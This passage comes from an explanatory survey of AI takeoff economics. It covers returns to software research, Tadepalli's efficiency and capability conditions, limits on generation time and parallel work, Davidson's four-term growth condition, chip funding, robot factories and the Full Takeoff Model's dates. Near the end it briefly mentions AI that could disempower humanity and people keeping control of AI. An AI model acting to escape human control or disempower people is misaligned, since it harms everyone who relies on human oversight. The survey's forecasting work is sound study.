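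r cannot stay above 1 forever, because efficiency on a given stock of chips has some physical maximum, where r would be zero. Forethought doubts that this limit lies just above human level, partly because companies will probably train the first fully automated researchers with far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. The argument also implies that acceleration is more likely if automation comes early, when more of the easy improvements remain.

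More fundamentally, the equation might assume the wrong relationship between effort and efficiency. The evidence for this relationship is mostly indirect. For example, costs in industries such as aerospace and shipbuilding tend to fall by a steady proportion with each doubling of cumulative production. Eth and Davidson consider their equation more plausible than the main alternatives, but concede that choosing the wrong equation could overturn their analysis.

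### Capability and efficiency

In the basic model, A raises only the number of AI researchers. Ord treats the model as something like a lower bound because a company could also use its research to make each AI more intelligent, and would presumably do some of both. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, has a different objection to counting researchers, which makes acceleration harder to achieve. If only total effort mattered, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible.

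His model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the research output that a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Better work on a task that AI can already do counts as efficiency, though most people would call it a gain in capability. The numbers of chips and human researchers are fixed, and the tasks are gross complements, so neglected tasks limit how much the others add to research output.

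Making AI more efficient eventually stops raising research output if AI can't take on more tasks, because people remain the bottleneck. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.61. At this value, if AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited computing power raises research output to at most 5.9 times what the human researchers could produce alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times. The ceiling rises only if AI takes over more tasks, and it has to rise quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

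If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, output can't keep growing, because a fixed stock of chips can run only so many AI researchers. When AI learns to do more tasks, the same number of AI researchers has to cover them all. Total output can't exceed the combined labour of the people and the AIs, which doesn't grow unless efficiency improves.

The model therefore has two conditions. Suppose that a 1% rise in the level of AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. Progress keeps accelerating only if both of these ratios exceed 1:

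- efficiency returns, λη/β;
- capability returns, λμ/((1 − σ)β).

When η is 1, the efficiency returns equal the basic model's r. In the long run, the smaller of the two ratios determines how progress behaves.

#### What recent data imply

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Half the weight in his efficiency estimate goes to the falling cost of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. With the effect of better hardware removed, this measure implies that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year. The other half goes to three measures of training efficiency, and all four together imply growth of about 2.5-fold a year. He measures research effort by the staff of leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates, measured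 as logarithms, is 1.07.

This result is sensitive to the choice of measures and research inputs. One of the training measures counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of training, which amount to a gain of just 9% a year. Without that measure, the efficiency returns would be 1.26. If experimental compute counts as a research input alongside staff, research effort has grown faster and the returns fall to 0.8.

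Tadepalli measures capability by the length of task that an AI completes half the time, using data from the evaluation organisation METR. Length here means the time a skilled human needs for the task. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days, and he attributes 46% of the growth to software. To convert task length into a share of research work, he fits a curve to the time people needed for METR's test tasks. On this curve, each doubling of the length that AI can handle automates about 60% of the remaining human work. He calculates capability returns of 3.45, so this condition seems to hold comfortably.

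But the curve is based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Fitting it from one hour upwards would cut the capability returns to about 1.4, and so would assuming that tasks can't substitute for each other at all. The condition still holds with either change alone, but making both cuts the returns to about 0.5.

Tadepalli accounts for such uncertainty by drawing values for all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, 200,000 times.

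| | Baseline | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and the data are noisy. He is more confident that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, because its returns are the smaller of the two in 80% of draws. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together would.

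The model also includes chips only for running AI researchers, so a shortage of computing power for training or experiments can't slow progress. Adding that constraint could only make acceleration harder. AI judgement that surpasses the best people's counts only as greater efficiency, although some forecasters expect better choices of research direction to drive an explosion. The share of research tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so sustained acceleration could begin before AI research is fully automated.

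### The time for one round of the loop

The law of motion treats improvement as continuous, so every small gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the search for the next. Real AI systems improve in steps, and Ord shows that the difference matters greatly for the most extreme forms of growth.

His notation is easy to misread. He writes the equation for AI-driven progress as dA/dt = kA^r, where r is the exponent 1 + λ − β rather than the ratio λ/β. Both definitions put the threshold at 1, but a given value above 1 means something different under each. The accelerating case above has an exponent of 1.2 and a ratio of 1.5. With λ still at 0.6, an exponent of 1.5 would correspond to a ratio of 6.

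Suppose that the first doubling in the accelerating case takes six months and that training a new model takes three. After five doublings, which take nearly two years, the equation predicts a doubling time of three months. From then on, each new model would have to be more than twice as efficient as the last to match the equation, and soon many times as efficient. Growth could still be faster than exponential if the gains per model kept increasing. But only a finite number of models can be trained before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so efficiency can't become infinite by then.

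Ord proves that capability can grow towards a vertical asymptote, passing every finite level before a fixed date, only if it grows without limit and the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. If generations take a year, then six months, then three months, and so on, the total never exceeds two years, so even small constant gains per generation produce an asymptote. No gain per generation is large enough to produce one if they take a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter, and so on, because the total time grows without bound.

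Forethought suggests that companies could shorten training times by using part of each efficiency improvement for speed. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. Companies would have a strong incentive to do this if models quickly became outdated. Ord accepts that generation times could fall a long way, but thinks it highly unlikely that they could fall to nearly zero. The quickest improvements, such as redesigning a scaffold, affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and would probably run out if the underlying model stayed the same.

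Losing the asymptote matters, even though few if any researchers expect infinite growth, because the equation predicts the most dramatic gains just before the asymptote, where a minimum generation time would have the most effect. In Ord's sketch of an explosion, growth speeds up while generation times fall towards the speed of machines, then continues at a very fast but constant rate, and finally levels off. Much of a takeoff could happen in the first two stages.

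In Ord's analysis, measured returns (r) above 1 over a few years are evidence for acceleration, but the long-run outcome depends on returns at capability levels that no one has yet reached and on how far generation times can fall. He therefore suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### Limits to working in parallel

In Epoch AI's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) identifies a different problem with the law of motion. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, but the equation still implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in any length of time, however short. Trammell gives the example of a factory that builds robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install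 and test improvements, probably several times over.

He concludes that at any moment there is a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful. He calls tools that raise this ceiling parallelization technology. One example is software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Progress then depends on either the available research effort or the ceiling, whichever is lower.

The accelerating case shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the ceiling already binds and rises in proportion to A^p. The growth rate of efficiency then varies with A^(λp − β), which leads to Trammell's three possibilities:

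- If p is at least 1, the ceiling rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, and the original result stands.
- If p is 0.8, progress still accelerates, but infinitely many doublings now take about 18.5 times as long as the first, compared with 7.7 before.
- If p is two-thirds, efficiency grows at a constant exponential rate.

With p below two-thirds, progress would slow down, even though r is still 1.5.

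AI research has two features that create such a ceiling. Training runs and experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier steps, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any single one faster. Researchers must also divide the work, learn from each other's results and avoid repeating them. AI systems may be far easier to coordinate than people, because copies can start with the same knowledge and share everything they find. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

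There are no good estimates of how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell thinks it is hard to estimate from past data because a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than the difficulty of coordinating them has. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping and how much the result changes with better coordination tools. Until someone does this, an estimate of r above 1 does not establish that AI research would accelerate. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably cause a technological explosion, so his argument is more about when it would happen than whether it would.

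### What the loop requires of the economy

Neither output nor revenue appears in the law of motion. Once the chips are in place, the loop depends only on the algorithms it improves, so AI does not have to raise productivity or GDP first. Slides by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, quote a forecast in which regulation could easily delay AI's spread through medicine and law, but automating AI research would still be enough to start the feedback loops.

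This makes late economic impact possible but not inevitable. The equation is the same whether AI companies bought the chips with earnings from an economic boom or with investors' money. It also starts when AI research is already fully automated, so it doesn't cover how long it took to get there.

How much the economy can change during the acceleration depends mainly on how long the first doubling takes. If it takes a month, ten doublings in the accelerating case take about six months, which is too short to build a chip factory and leaves most firms little time to reorganise. If it takes six months, the same ten doublings take almost three years. Businesses could adopt several generations of AI in that time, and AI companies could buy many more chips. Takeoff can therefore be slow even if r is above 1, but the assumption of fixed hardware is then harder to defend.

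Cunningham and colleagues concentrate on the feedback loop within AI research partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower, but over several years those loops could change the result. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add a loop in which higher output funds more research, and find that growth can become explosive when the combined loops outweigh diminishing returns. Software returns below 1 would then no longer rule out an explosion, but the acceleration would depend on the economy.

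## Growth theory with chips and economic output in the loop

Even if the software loop fades by itself, AI progress could still accelerate, because AI can help design better chips and its earnings can pay for more of them. The 2026 growth model by Davidson and colleagues combines these two loops with the software loop and gives a single condition for runaway growth.

### The four-term condition

The model divides the economy into software research, hardware research, research on all other technology, and the production of goods and services. AI can do some share f of the tasks in each sector. The amount of AI labour is the product of algorithmic efficiency, the computing power that a dollar buys, and spending on chips, which grows in proportion to output.

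Suppose that the amount of AI labour rises by 1%. The rise feeds back in four ways:

- Software research gets fS% more effort, which eventually makes algorithms fS/βS% more efficient.
- Hardware research gets fH% more effort, so a dollar eventually buys fH/βH% more computing power.
- Output rises by fY% once the stock of buildings and machines has grown in step, and spending on chips rises with it.
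- Research on other technology gets fA% more effort. This eventually raises output by fA/((1 − α)βA)%, and spending on chips again rises with output.

Each β measures how quickly ideas in that field get harder to find, after allowing for duplicated work. The field's returns to research, called r in the software loop, are therefore 1/β. Capital's share of income is α, and labour's is 1 − α. The letter A now stands for general technology instead of the efficiency of AI algorithms.

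All four effects increase AI labour, so they add up. Growth is explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if the original 1% comes back as more than 1%:

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1.

If AI does all of software research and nothing else, this condition reduces to 1/βS > 1, the threshold for the software loop with fixed hardware.

Davidson and colleagues use values of about 1 for βS, 0.2 for βH and 3.1 for βA. Fully automating software research would therefore add 1 to the sum, production 1, hardware research 5 and other research about 0.5. The last figure depends on labour's share of income, but any share from 50% to 70% gives the same results to the nearest percentage point.

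| Where AI takes over tasks | Share of tasks at which the sum reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research alone | 20% |
| Software research alone | 100% |
| Production of goods and services alone | 100% |
| Research on other technology alone | Never reaches 1 |

Hardware research has such a large effect because effort there has produced such large gains. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold. That is about four doublings of investment and twenty of computing power, or nearly five doublings of computing power for each doubling of investment, which agrees with a βH of 0.2. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in their own summary of the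 work, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, that automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the impact of automating one in the production of final goods. With the values above, that ratio is only five, and automating a task in research on other technology has about a tenth of the effect of automating one in hardware research.

The rest of the table depends heavily on βS. Full automation of software research only just reaches the threshold because βS is about 1, but the evidence is consistent with values from 0.5 to 2. If βS were 2, automating half of software research would be enough. If it were 0.5, full automation would bring the sum only halfway to the threshold, and AI would also have to take over 10% of hardware research to reach it.

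Growth rises well before the threshold, but most of the rise comes late. In the model, automating 8% of tasks in every sector doubles the economy's long-run growth rate. The sum is then about 0.6, so each increase in AI labour leads to a further increase 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original increase. At 12%, the sum is about 0.9 and the total is roughly ten times the original increase. If automation were even across sectors, the economic impact would therefore come early, with growth speeding up while people still did most of the work, including most AI research.

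The formula also allows AI labour to grow explosively with no effect on GDP. This happens if AI takes over 17% of software and hardware research but nothing in the other two sectors. Both terms that run through output are then zero, because nobody can yet use AI labour to produce anything except better AI.

### How likely each loop is to sustain acceleration

Forethought uses the same rule of adding up returns to estimate how likely each loop is to keep AI progress accelerating once AI has fully automated the work. The estimates leave out regulation and deliberate slowdowns.

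| What AI improves | Chance that the loop is enough alone | Chance when combined with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 50% | |
| Chip technology | About 65% | About 75% |
| Chip production | About 80% | About 90% |

For chip technology, the note starts from returns of about 5 and assumes that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, which lowers the figure to 3. It then doubles this because better chips also allow AI companies to train more capable models, and reduces it to around 4 because returns fall as researchers use up the easier ideas. The note lowers the figure again, by an unstated amount, because semiconductor experts think current technology is approaching fundamental limits. If the correct figure were 3, AI would have to automate a third of hardware research, instead of a fifth, for that sector alone to reach the threshold. With automation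 in all four sectors, the required share would rise from 13% to 18%.

The argument about chip production relies on robots that can build chip factories and more robots. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, so returns are exactly 1. Any improvement in robot technology raises returns above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower them, though innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. The four-term condition implies the same for an economy where AI and machines do all the production. Its terms then sum to 1 and growth is a fast but steady exponential, which any contribution from research makes explosive.

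Forethought's combined chances are lower than they would be if the loops were independent, because the same facts could weaken several loops at once. For example, extra intelligence might not help much with research if experiments take most of the time. If the loops were independent, the chance that either software or chip technology would suffice alone would be about 82%, even before counting cases where only the two together suffice. Forethought gives 75%. The shared dependence also makes both no acceleration and very fast acceleration more likely than separate estimates would suggest.

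These are judgements from a rough research note, not calculations from data. They also aren't independent support for the four-term condition, since the note draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, who co-wrote the growth model paper. They are useful mainly for showing that the slower the loop, the more confident Forethought is that it can sustain acceleration.

### Whether growth explodes, and when

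The four-term condition compares each round of feedback with the one before but leaves out how long a round takes. In the software loop, for example, if returns are 1.05 and there is no duplicated work, each doubling of efficiency takes 3.2% less time than the last, and the infinite series takes about 31 times as long as the first doubling. With returns of 1.5, it takes 4.8 times as long. If the first doubling took one year, the series would end after about 31 years in the first case and under five in the second, although both are explosive. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about the full model, in which an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach the point where output becomes infinite in the equations.

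Davidson and colleagues estimate the date of a "singularity", when their equations give infinite output, using a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and the singularity arrives within six years.

With the values above, software research contributes 1 to the sum, hardware research 0.25, production 0.05 and other research about 0.03, for a total of 1.33. Software research alone would only just reach the threshold of 1. The small amount of automation outside software raises the total above it, and three-quarters of that increase comes from hardware research. The total would stay above 1 even if the returns to software research were lower, as long as they were above about 0.67. Most but not all of the range that Forethought considers plausible with hardware fixed meets that condition.

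In this simulation, people still do 95% of the work in the ordinary economy when AI research is fully automated. Most of the growth comes afterwards, so the economic impact is late. AI could pass many capability milestones long before the equations reach infinity, so six years is not the length of the takeoff. Ord's objection to infinite growth in finite time also applies, because training a model and making a chip both take some minimum time.

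#### Bottlenecks

Both the 13% threshold and the six-year simulation depend on the Cobb–Douglas assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1. Each 1% increase in AI labour then raises a sector's output by a fixed percentage, set by AI's share of the sector's tasks, however abundant AI labour becomes. If tasks are gross complements, that percentage falls as AI labour grows, because the tasks that only people can do limit output. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and consider such bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI.

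The effect can be large. Suppose that AI does 20% of the tasks in hardware research, that each task initially gets the same amount of labour, and that the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. At first, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by 0.2%, and multiplying by 5 gives a sum of 1, which is the threshold. After AI labour has grown tenfold, another 1% raises effort by only 0.024%, and the sum falls to 0.12.

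AI can avoid this by taking over more tasks. To keep the sum at 1 in this example, it would have to do 44% of the tasks by the time AI labour had grown tenfold, 71% after a hundredfold increase and 89% after a thousandfold one. This is the sense in which Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. The headline figure of 13% is therefore much weaker support for expecting an easy explosion, because reaching it would only start a process that stalls unless AI keeps learning to do new work. Tadepalli's model of AI research has a similar requirement, and in both models the speed of automation is an input that has to be estimated.

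### The loops that run through output

Cunningham and colleagues derive a related condition from the links between AI capability, algorithms and output. They start from the software loop, which they call the core loop. They then add the loops in which more capable AI raises output and the output pays for more chips and data. In simplified notation, capability keeps accelerating if

core loop + y × (c + e) > 1.

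Here y is the percentage by which output rises when capability rises by 1%, and c is the percentage by which capability rises with 1% more training compute and data. The letter e is the percentage by which capability eventually rises with 1% more compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, both of which improve the algorithms.

If the core loop has a strength of 0.6, the economic loops must supply more than 0.4, which requires y to be above 0.2 if c and e add up to 2. The paper's rough calibration also implies a core loop strength of about 0.6, because a unit of capability has recently raised research productivity by around 9% when 15% would be needed. If y is zero, the second term disappears and only the core loop remains, as in the models with fixed hardware.

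At the other extreme, y × c alone could be above 1. Capability would then accelerate even if algorithms never improved, because more capable AI would earn enough to pay for the compute and data to train even more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the full condition, which requires measuring five links outside the core loop.

If output means one AI company's revenue instead of GDP, y is already well above zero. 80,000 Hours estimates that frontier AI companies increase their computing power three- to fourfold each year and their revenue four- to fivefold, and takes this as a sign that the loop is already working. At the midpoints of those ranges, revenue grew about 1.2 times as fast as computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite threefold growth in revenue and 3.3-fold growth in the world's stock of AI chips, which gives a ratio of 0.9. Neither ratio isolates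 the effect of chips, because algorithms improved over the same period and customers were still discovering what the products could do. Revenue and computing power are growing together, but these data don't establish that the loop between them would keep accelerating.

The condition also assumes that companies invest a constant share of output in compute and data. Companies that raise this share can grow faster for a while without a stronger feedback loop, but the share can't rise forever.

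### Narrow and broad capabilities

A company can speed up its AI research without speeding up the economy if it improves only the narrow capabilities that produce better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues show that the condition for the core loop doesn't include the broad capabilities that raise output. Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from each improvement in algorithms, and on whether that gain shrinks.

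In the accelerating case from the models with fixed hardware, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by about 15%. Suppose that a 1% gain in efficiency at first raises broad capabilities by 1%, but that this effect shrinks by 19% with each doubling of efficiency. The growth rate of broad capabilities then falls by about 7% with each doubling, even though algorithms improve ever faster. Broad capabilities never rise by more than a factor of about 28, however efficient the algorithms become.

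Such a gap could arise because learning to run a hospital or negotiate a contract requires data that nobody has collected. Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow acceleration to extend beyond AI research. Progress might be very fast in mathematics, software and computational chemistry, where a closed system can test results, but slow in messier fields.

The core loop itself could stall for a similar reason. If training a model requires two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, then even cutting that step's computing needs to zero would only double overall efficiency. The paper calls the result a "growth spurt", a real acceleration that fades once the other step uses nearly all the computing power. A few months of fast progress in automated research would therefore be weak evidence of a lasting explosion.

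The authors acknowledge that dividing capabilities into narrow and broad is a simplification. A system built only to improve algorithms might discover how AI can learn from very few examples, and a lack of data would then no longer be an obstacle in the rest of the economy. It is therefore easier to argue that economic impact will be delayed than that it will be held back permanently.

The companies with the best AI might also use it mainly to automate their own research rather than for broad economic purposes, in which case progress could accelerate before most of the world noticed (Ho and Whitfill 2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*). A company can keep this focus on research for as long as it doesn't need customers to pay for its next generation of chips.

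### Who pays for the chips

If takeoff depends on new hardware, someone has to pay for that hardware. Under the law of motion for algorithms, when returns to software research (r) are below 1 and the stock of chips grows at a constant rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at a constant rate too, r/(1 − r) times that of the chips. With r at 0.7, efficiency grows 2.3 times as fast as the stock of chips. This may be very fast, but for progress to keep speeding up, the growth rate of computing power must keep rising.

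Computing power grows when people spend more on chips or when each dollar buys more. If AI progress depends on hardware, keeping it accelerating requires spending to grow faster and faster, unless improvements in chip design accelerate enough by themselves. That spending requires rapidly rising revenue at AI companies or rapidly rising funding from investors and governments.

Outside capital can replace revenue for a few years. If companies spend $100 billion a year on chips and triple the amount every year, they will be spending $2.7 trillion after three years, a little over 2% of current world output, and $24 trillion after five, about a fifth of it. Investors who expect enormous profits might pay for the first few increases, but they can't pay for many more unless AI has made the economy much larger. Cunningham and colleagues list the possibility that AI developers "run out of GDP" among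 the best arguments against a lasting acceleration.

On the same figures, GDP growth could look normal well into a hardware-dependent takeoff. Revenue of $300 billion or even $900 billion is under 1% of world output, so an AI company or the whole industry could grow very quickly without much effect on growth statistics. In the year that revenue went from $2.7 trillion to $8.1 trillion, however, the increase would be larger than a typical year's growth in the world economy. Some of this revenue would come at the expense of other businesses and so wouldn't add to GDP. But chips and data centres also count as investment in GDP, so a build-up on this scale would be hard to miss even if the AI it supported did nothing useful.

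Acceleration that needs new hardware can therefore coincide with late economic impact in two situations. One is a short takeoff that begins when the AI industry is small and ends before the industry's spending reaches the size of a large national economy. The other is a longer takeoff in which outside funders pay for years without evidence of a return, and their spending grows more slowly than in the example. A government might provide such funding for military reasons, without expecting revenue. Without such a funder, a slow takeoff that depends on hardware will probably have early impact, because AI companies have to sell something useful to a large part of the economy to keep growing.

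The chip technology loop is a partial exception. If AI designs chips that do ten times as much computation for the same price, a company can replace its old chips without spending more than it did before. This loop needs continued spending on chips, but that spending doesn't have to grow. It could sustain acceleration without rising revenue if factories can turn new designs into large numbers of chips quickly enough.

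Revenue must also exceed the cost of the chips used to earn it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human professional, which could bring in $20 or even $200 an hour. At that rate, AI companies would buy as many chips as factories could make. But competition between them would push prices down towards $2, and customers would keep most of the benefit. Demand is also limited while AI can't act in the physical world. 80,000 Hours argues that once everyone has a hundred digital experts to check every decision, one more chip would earn less than it costs, and the intelligence explosion would fizzle out.

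Besides money, local opposition can be an obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They add that if progress depends on chips, even small delays in selling AI products would slow it by reducing revenue. A software-only acceleration would avoid both problems.

These differences help explain why forecasters tend to hold particular combinations of views. 80,000 Hours describes two camps. The first, whose members often have backgrounds in mathematics or computer science, expects the software loop to produce an intelligence explosion within 3 to 12 months, while the rest of the world looks much the same. The second, mostly economists, expects chips and robots to matter most and the acceleration to take 5 to 20 years.

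### Factories that build factories

Robots could remove the limit on demand by letting AI do physical work, and they would also make chip production a fully automatic loop. *The industrial explosion*, a post published by Forethought, divides the process into stages. At first, AI tells human workers what to do and how to do it better, which the post argues could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers. With current physical technology and full automation of intellectual work, robots and their factories could make a complete copy of themselves about once a year. Later, microscopic machines might copy themselves even faster.

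Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from data on American industry. He estimates that a fully automated economy would double its output roughly every year. According to Forethought's interview with him, *How fast is post-AGI growth*, he uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to estimate how quickly an economy could reproduce its own equipment if labour were free. The interview also reports that this result holds under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

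80,000 Hours cites a lower estimate from a model by Epoch AI, in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 raise economic growth to 30% a year, so output doubles about every 2.6 years. If the robots also make discoveries that raise productivity, growth accelerates from there.

How soon this could begin is less clear. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years on average, and that it can't grow much faster than this until new factories open. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move slowly and accurately, currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, about 30 times the current level. 80,000 Hours suggests that converted car factories might make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year, at least 200 times that limit. Epoch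 AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand. Its figures describe an industry that people still run, so they don't contradict Binder's estimate for an economy with free labour, but they suggest a delay of years before such an economy starts.

Forethought considers the chip production loop the most likely to sustain acceleration, but the fully automated version would probably start last. The estimates of annual doubling assume that AI can already do all intellectual work, including AI research, so any boom that depends on that ability would come after full automation and count as late economic impact. Even then, a stock of factories that doubles every year could contribute only about one doubling to a one-year takeoff. Early impact from chip production would have to come from the weaker version of the loop, in which AI companies use their revenue to pay people to expand production.

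## Simulations that put dates on capability and output

Simulations can put dates on AI progress because, unlike a condition for explosive growth, they include where AI stands today and how long each round of progress takes. They start from estimates of current capability, spending and research effort, then repeatedly calculate how much AI can do and how fast the next gains will come. They differ most in what they leave out. Some hold the stock of chips fixed, most ignore the economy, and only two of those below calculate world output.

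Two quantities may rise together in a simulation because the modeller wrote an equation tying one to the other. So a forecast that AI capability and economic growth will rise together is evidence of a link only if the model could have produced a different result.

### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, treats takeoff as a distance covered at some speed. The distance is the increase in effective training compute needed to go from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. The speed is how fast the effective compute used in the largest training run grows. AI counts as able to do a task only if businesses could profitably hand the task to it within a year of making this a priority, and if there are enough chips to replace everyone who does the task.

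Davidson's best guess for the distance is four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, but he considers anything from one to eight plausible. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest about two. The training run for OpenAI's GPT-3 was about 300 times bigger than GPT-2's, so the distance would be about five orders of magnitude if crossing it takes two more improvements as large as the one between those models.

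He first estimates the speed assuming no help from AI. Once investors recognise what AI could earn, effective compute in the largest run grows about fivefold a year, while developers claim a rising share of the world's AI chips. When that share reaches its limit, growth falls to about 2.5-fold a year. At these rates, effective compute takes about eight years to grow by four orders of magnitude.

The full simulation adds AI's own contribution. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research, each of which combines human labour, AI labour and capital. At every step, the size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. AI labour then raises output, which pays for the next training run, and speeds up both kinds of research, which improve that run. The estimate of takeoff changes considerably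 as Davidson adds these parts.

| What the calculation includes | Takeoff, in years |
|---|---|
| Rising human investment, simple calculation | 8 |
| Rising human investment, with more of the bottlenecks | 12 |
| The same, plus AI's contribution to research and output | 5 |
| Many runs with randomly drawn inputs, which lower the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude | 4 |
| The same, plus the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work | 3 |

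AI's help therefore more than halves the length of takeoff, but the final median also depends on how Davidson draws the inputs. He discards draws that imply AI could already do more than 1% of the economy's tasks or 5% of AI research tasks, which shrinks the gap. Another version of the model gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years.

#### Why an earlier date comes with a faster takeoff

The most important input is how much computation it would have taken to train fully capable AI with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's main runs use a median of about 10^36 operations, and he repeated them with a median of about 10^31.

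| | About 10^36 operations | About 10^31 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Median date when AI could do all cognitive tasks | Early 2043 | Late 2033 |
| Median takeoff, tasks across the economy | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Range from the 10th to the 90th percentile | 0.8 to 12.5 years | 0.5 to 6.1 years |
| Median takeoff, tasks in AI research | 4.3 years | 3.7 years |

Lower requirements bring the date forward by almost a decade and shorten takeoff by more than a year. Takeoff is shorter partly because AI that can do 20% of tasks must lie somewhere between today's AI and fully capable AI. If those two are close together, the step from 20% of tasks to all of them must be small. Developers also reach the start of takeoff while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so they can cover much of the remaining distance just by raising that share.

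This second mechanism produces most of the takeoffs shorter than a year. It needs neither better algorithms nor new chips, so it doesn't fit either answer to the hardware question. It gives only a one-off gain, like the hardware overhang in the earlier scenario arguments.

Davidson built part of the correlation into the random draws. He assumed that lower requirements tend to go with a smaller gap and with faster growth in investment, because investment then starts from a lower base. The limit on the gap would hold without these assumptions, but they strengthen the pattern.

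The pattern reverses if the requirements for full automation stay fixed and only the gap changes. With a wider gap, AI can automate 20% of tasks earlier and has longer to help with research, so takeoff is slower but ends sooner. Davidson finds that narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays its end by about three. An earlier forecast for full automation is therefore a reason to expect a faster takeoff only if the forecast changed because full automation looks easier, and it can imply a slower takeoff if the forecast changed because today's AI is already speeding up research.

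#### When output rises in the model

In the model, output depends directly on automation. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, so output at least doubles. Very abundant AI labour raises output further, but the tasks people still do limit the gain. In a simplified version without capital, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. The upper limit corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about two-thirds. Automating 20% of tasks, which is only the start of takeoff, would then raise output by 25% to 95%.

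The main runs show the same acceleration well before the end. The figures below are median doubling times in years, with each median calculated separately, so a row doesn't describe any single run.

| Years before AI could do all cognitive tasks | Efficiency of algorithms | Computing power per dollar | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
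| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A doubling time of 8.4 years means growth of almost 9% a year, and one of 2.4 years means about 33%. Economic impact therefore seems to come early, though AI research may be fully automated somewhat before everything else, and some of the rise in growth would then come after that.

But the model lets businesses use AI for a task as soon as AI can do it, and Davidson says this strongly suggests that the model's growth rates are too high. He expects AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them. If people keep control of AI, he expects its actual deployment to take about ten years to go from 20% of tasks to over 95%. On those numbers, much of the economic effect would come after capability takeoff has ended. Still, he gives only about a 15% chance that AI will add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before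 it could disempower humanity. That sum was about 3% of world output when he wrote, so he expected a noticeable economic effect first, though not necessarily the boom in the simulation.

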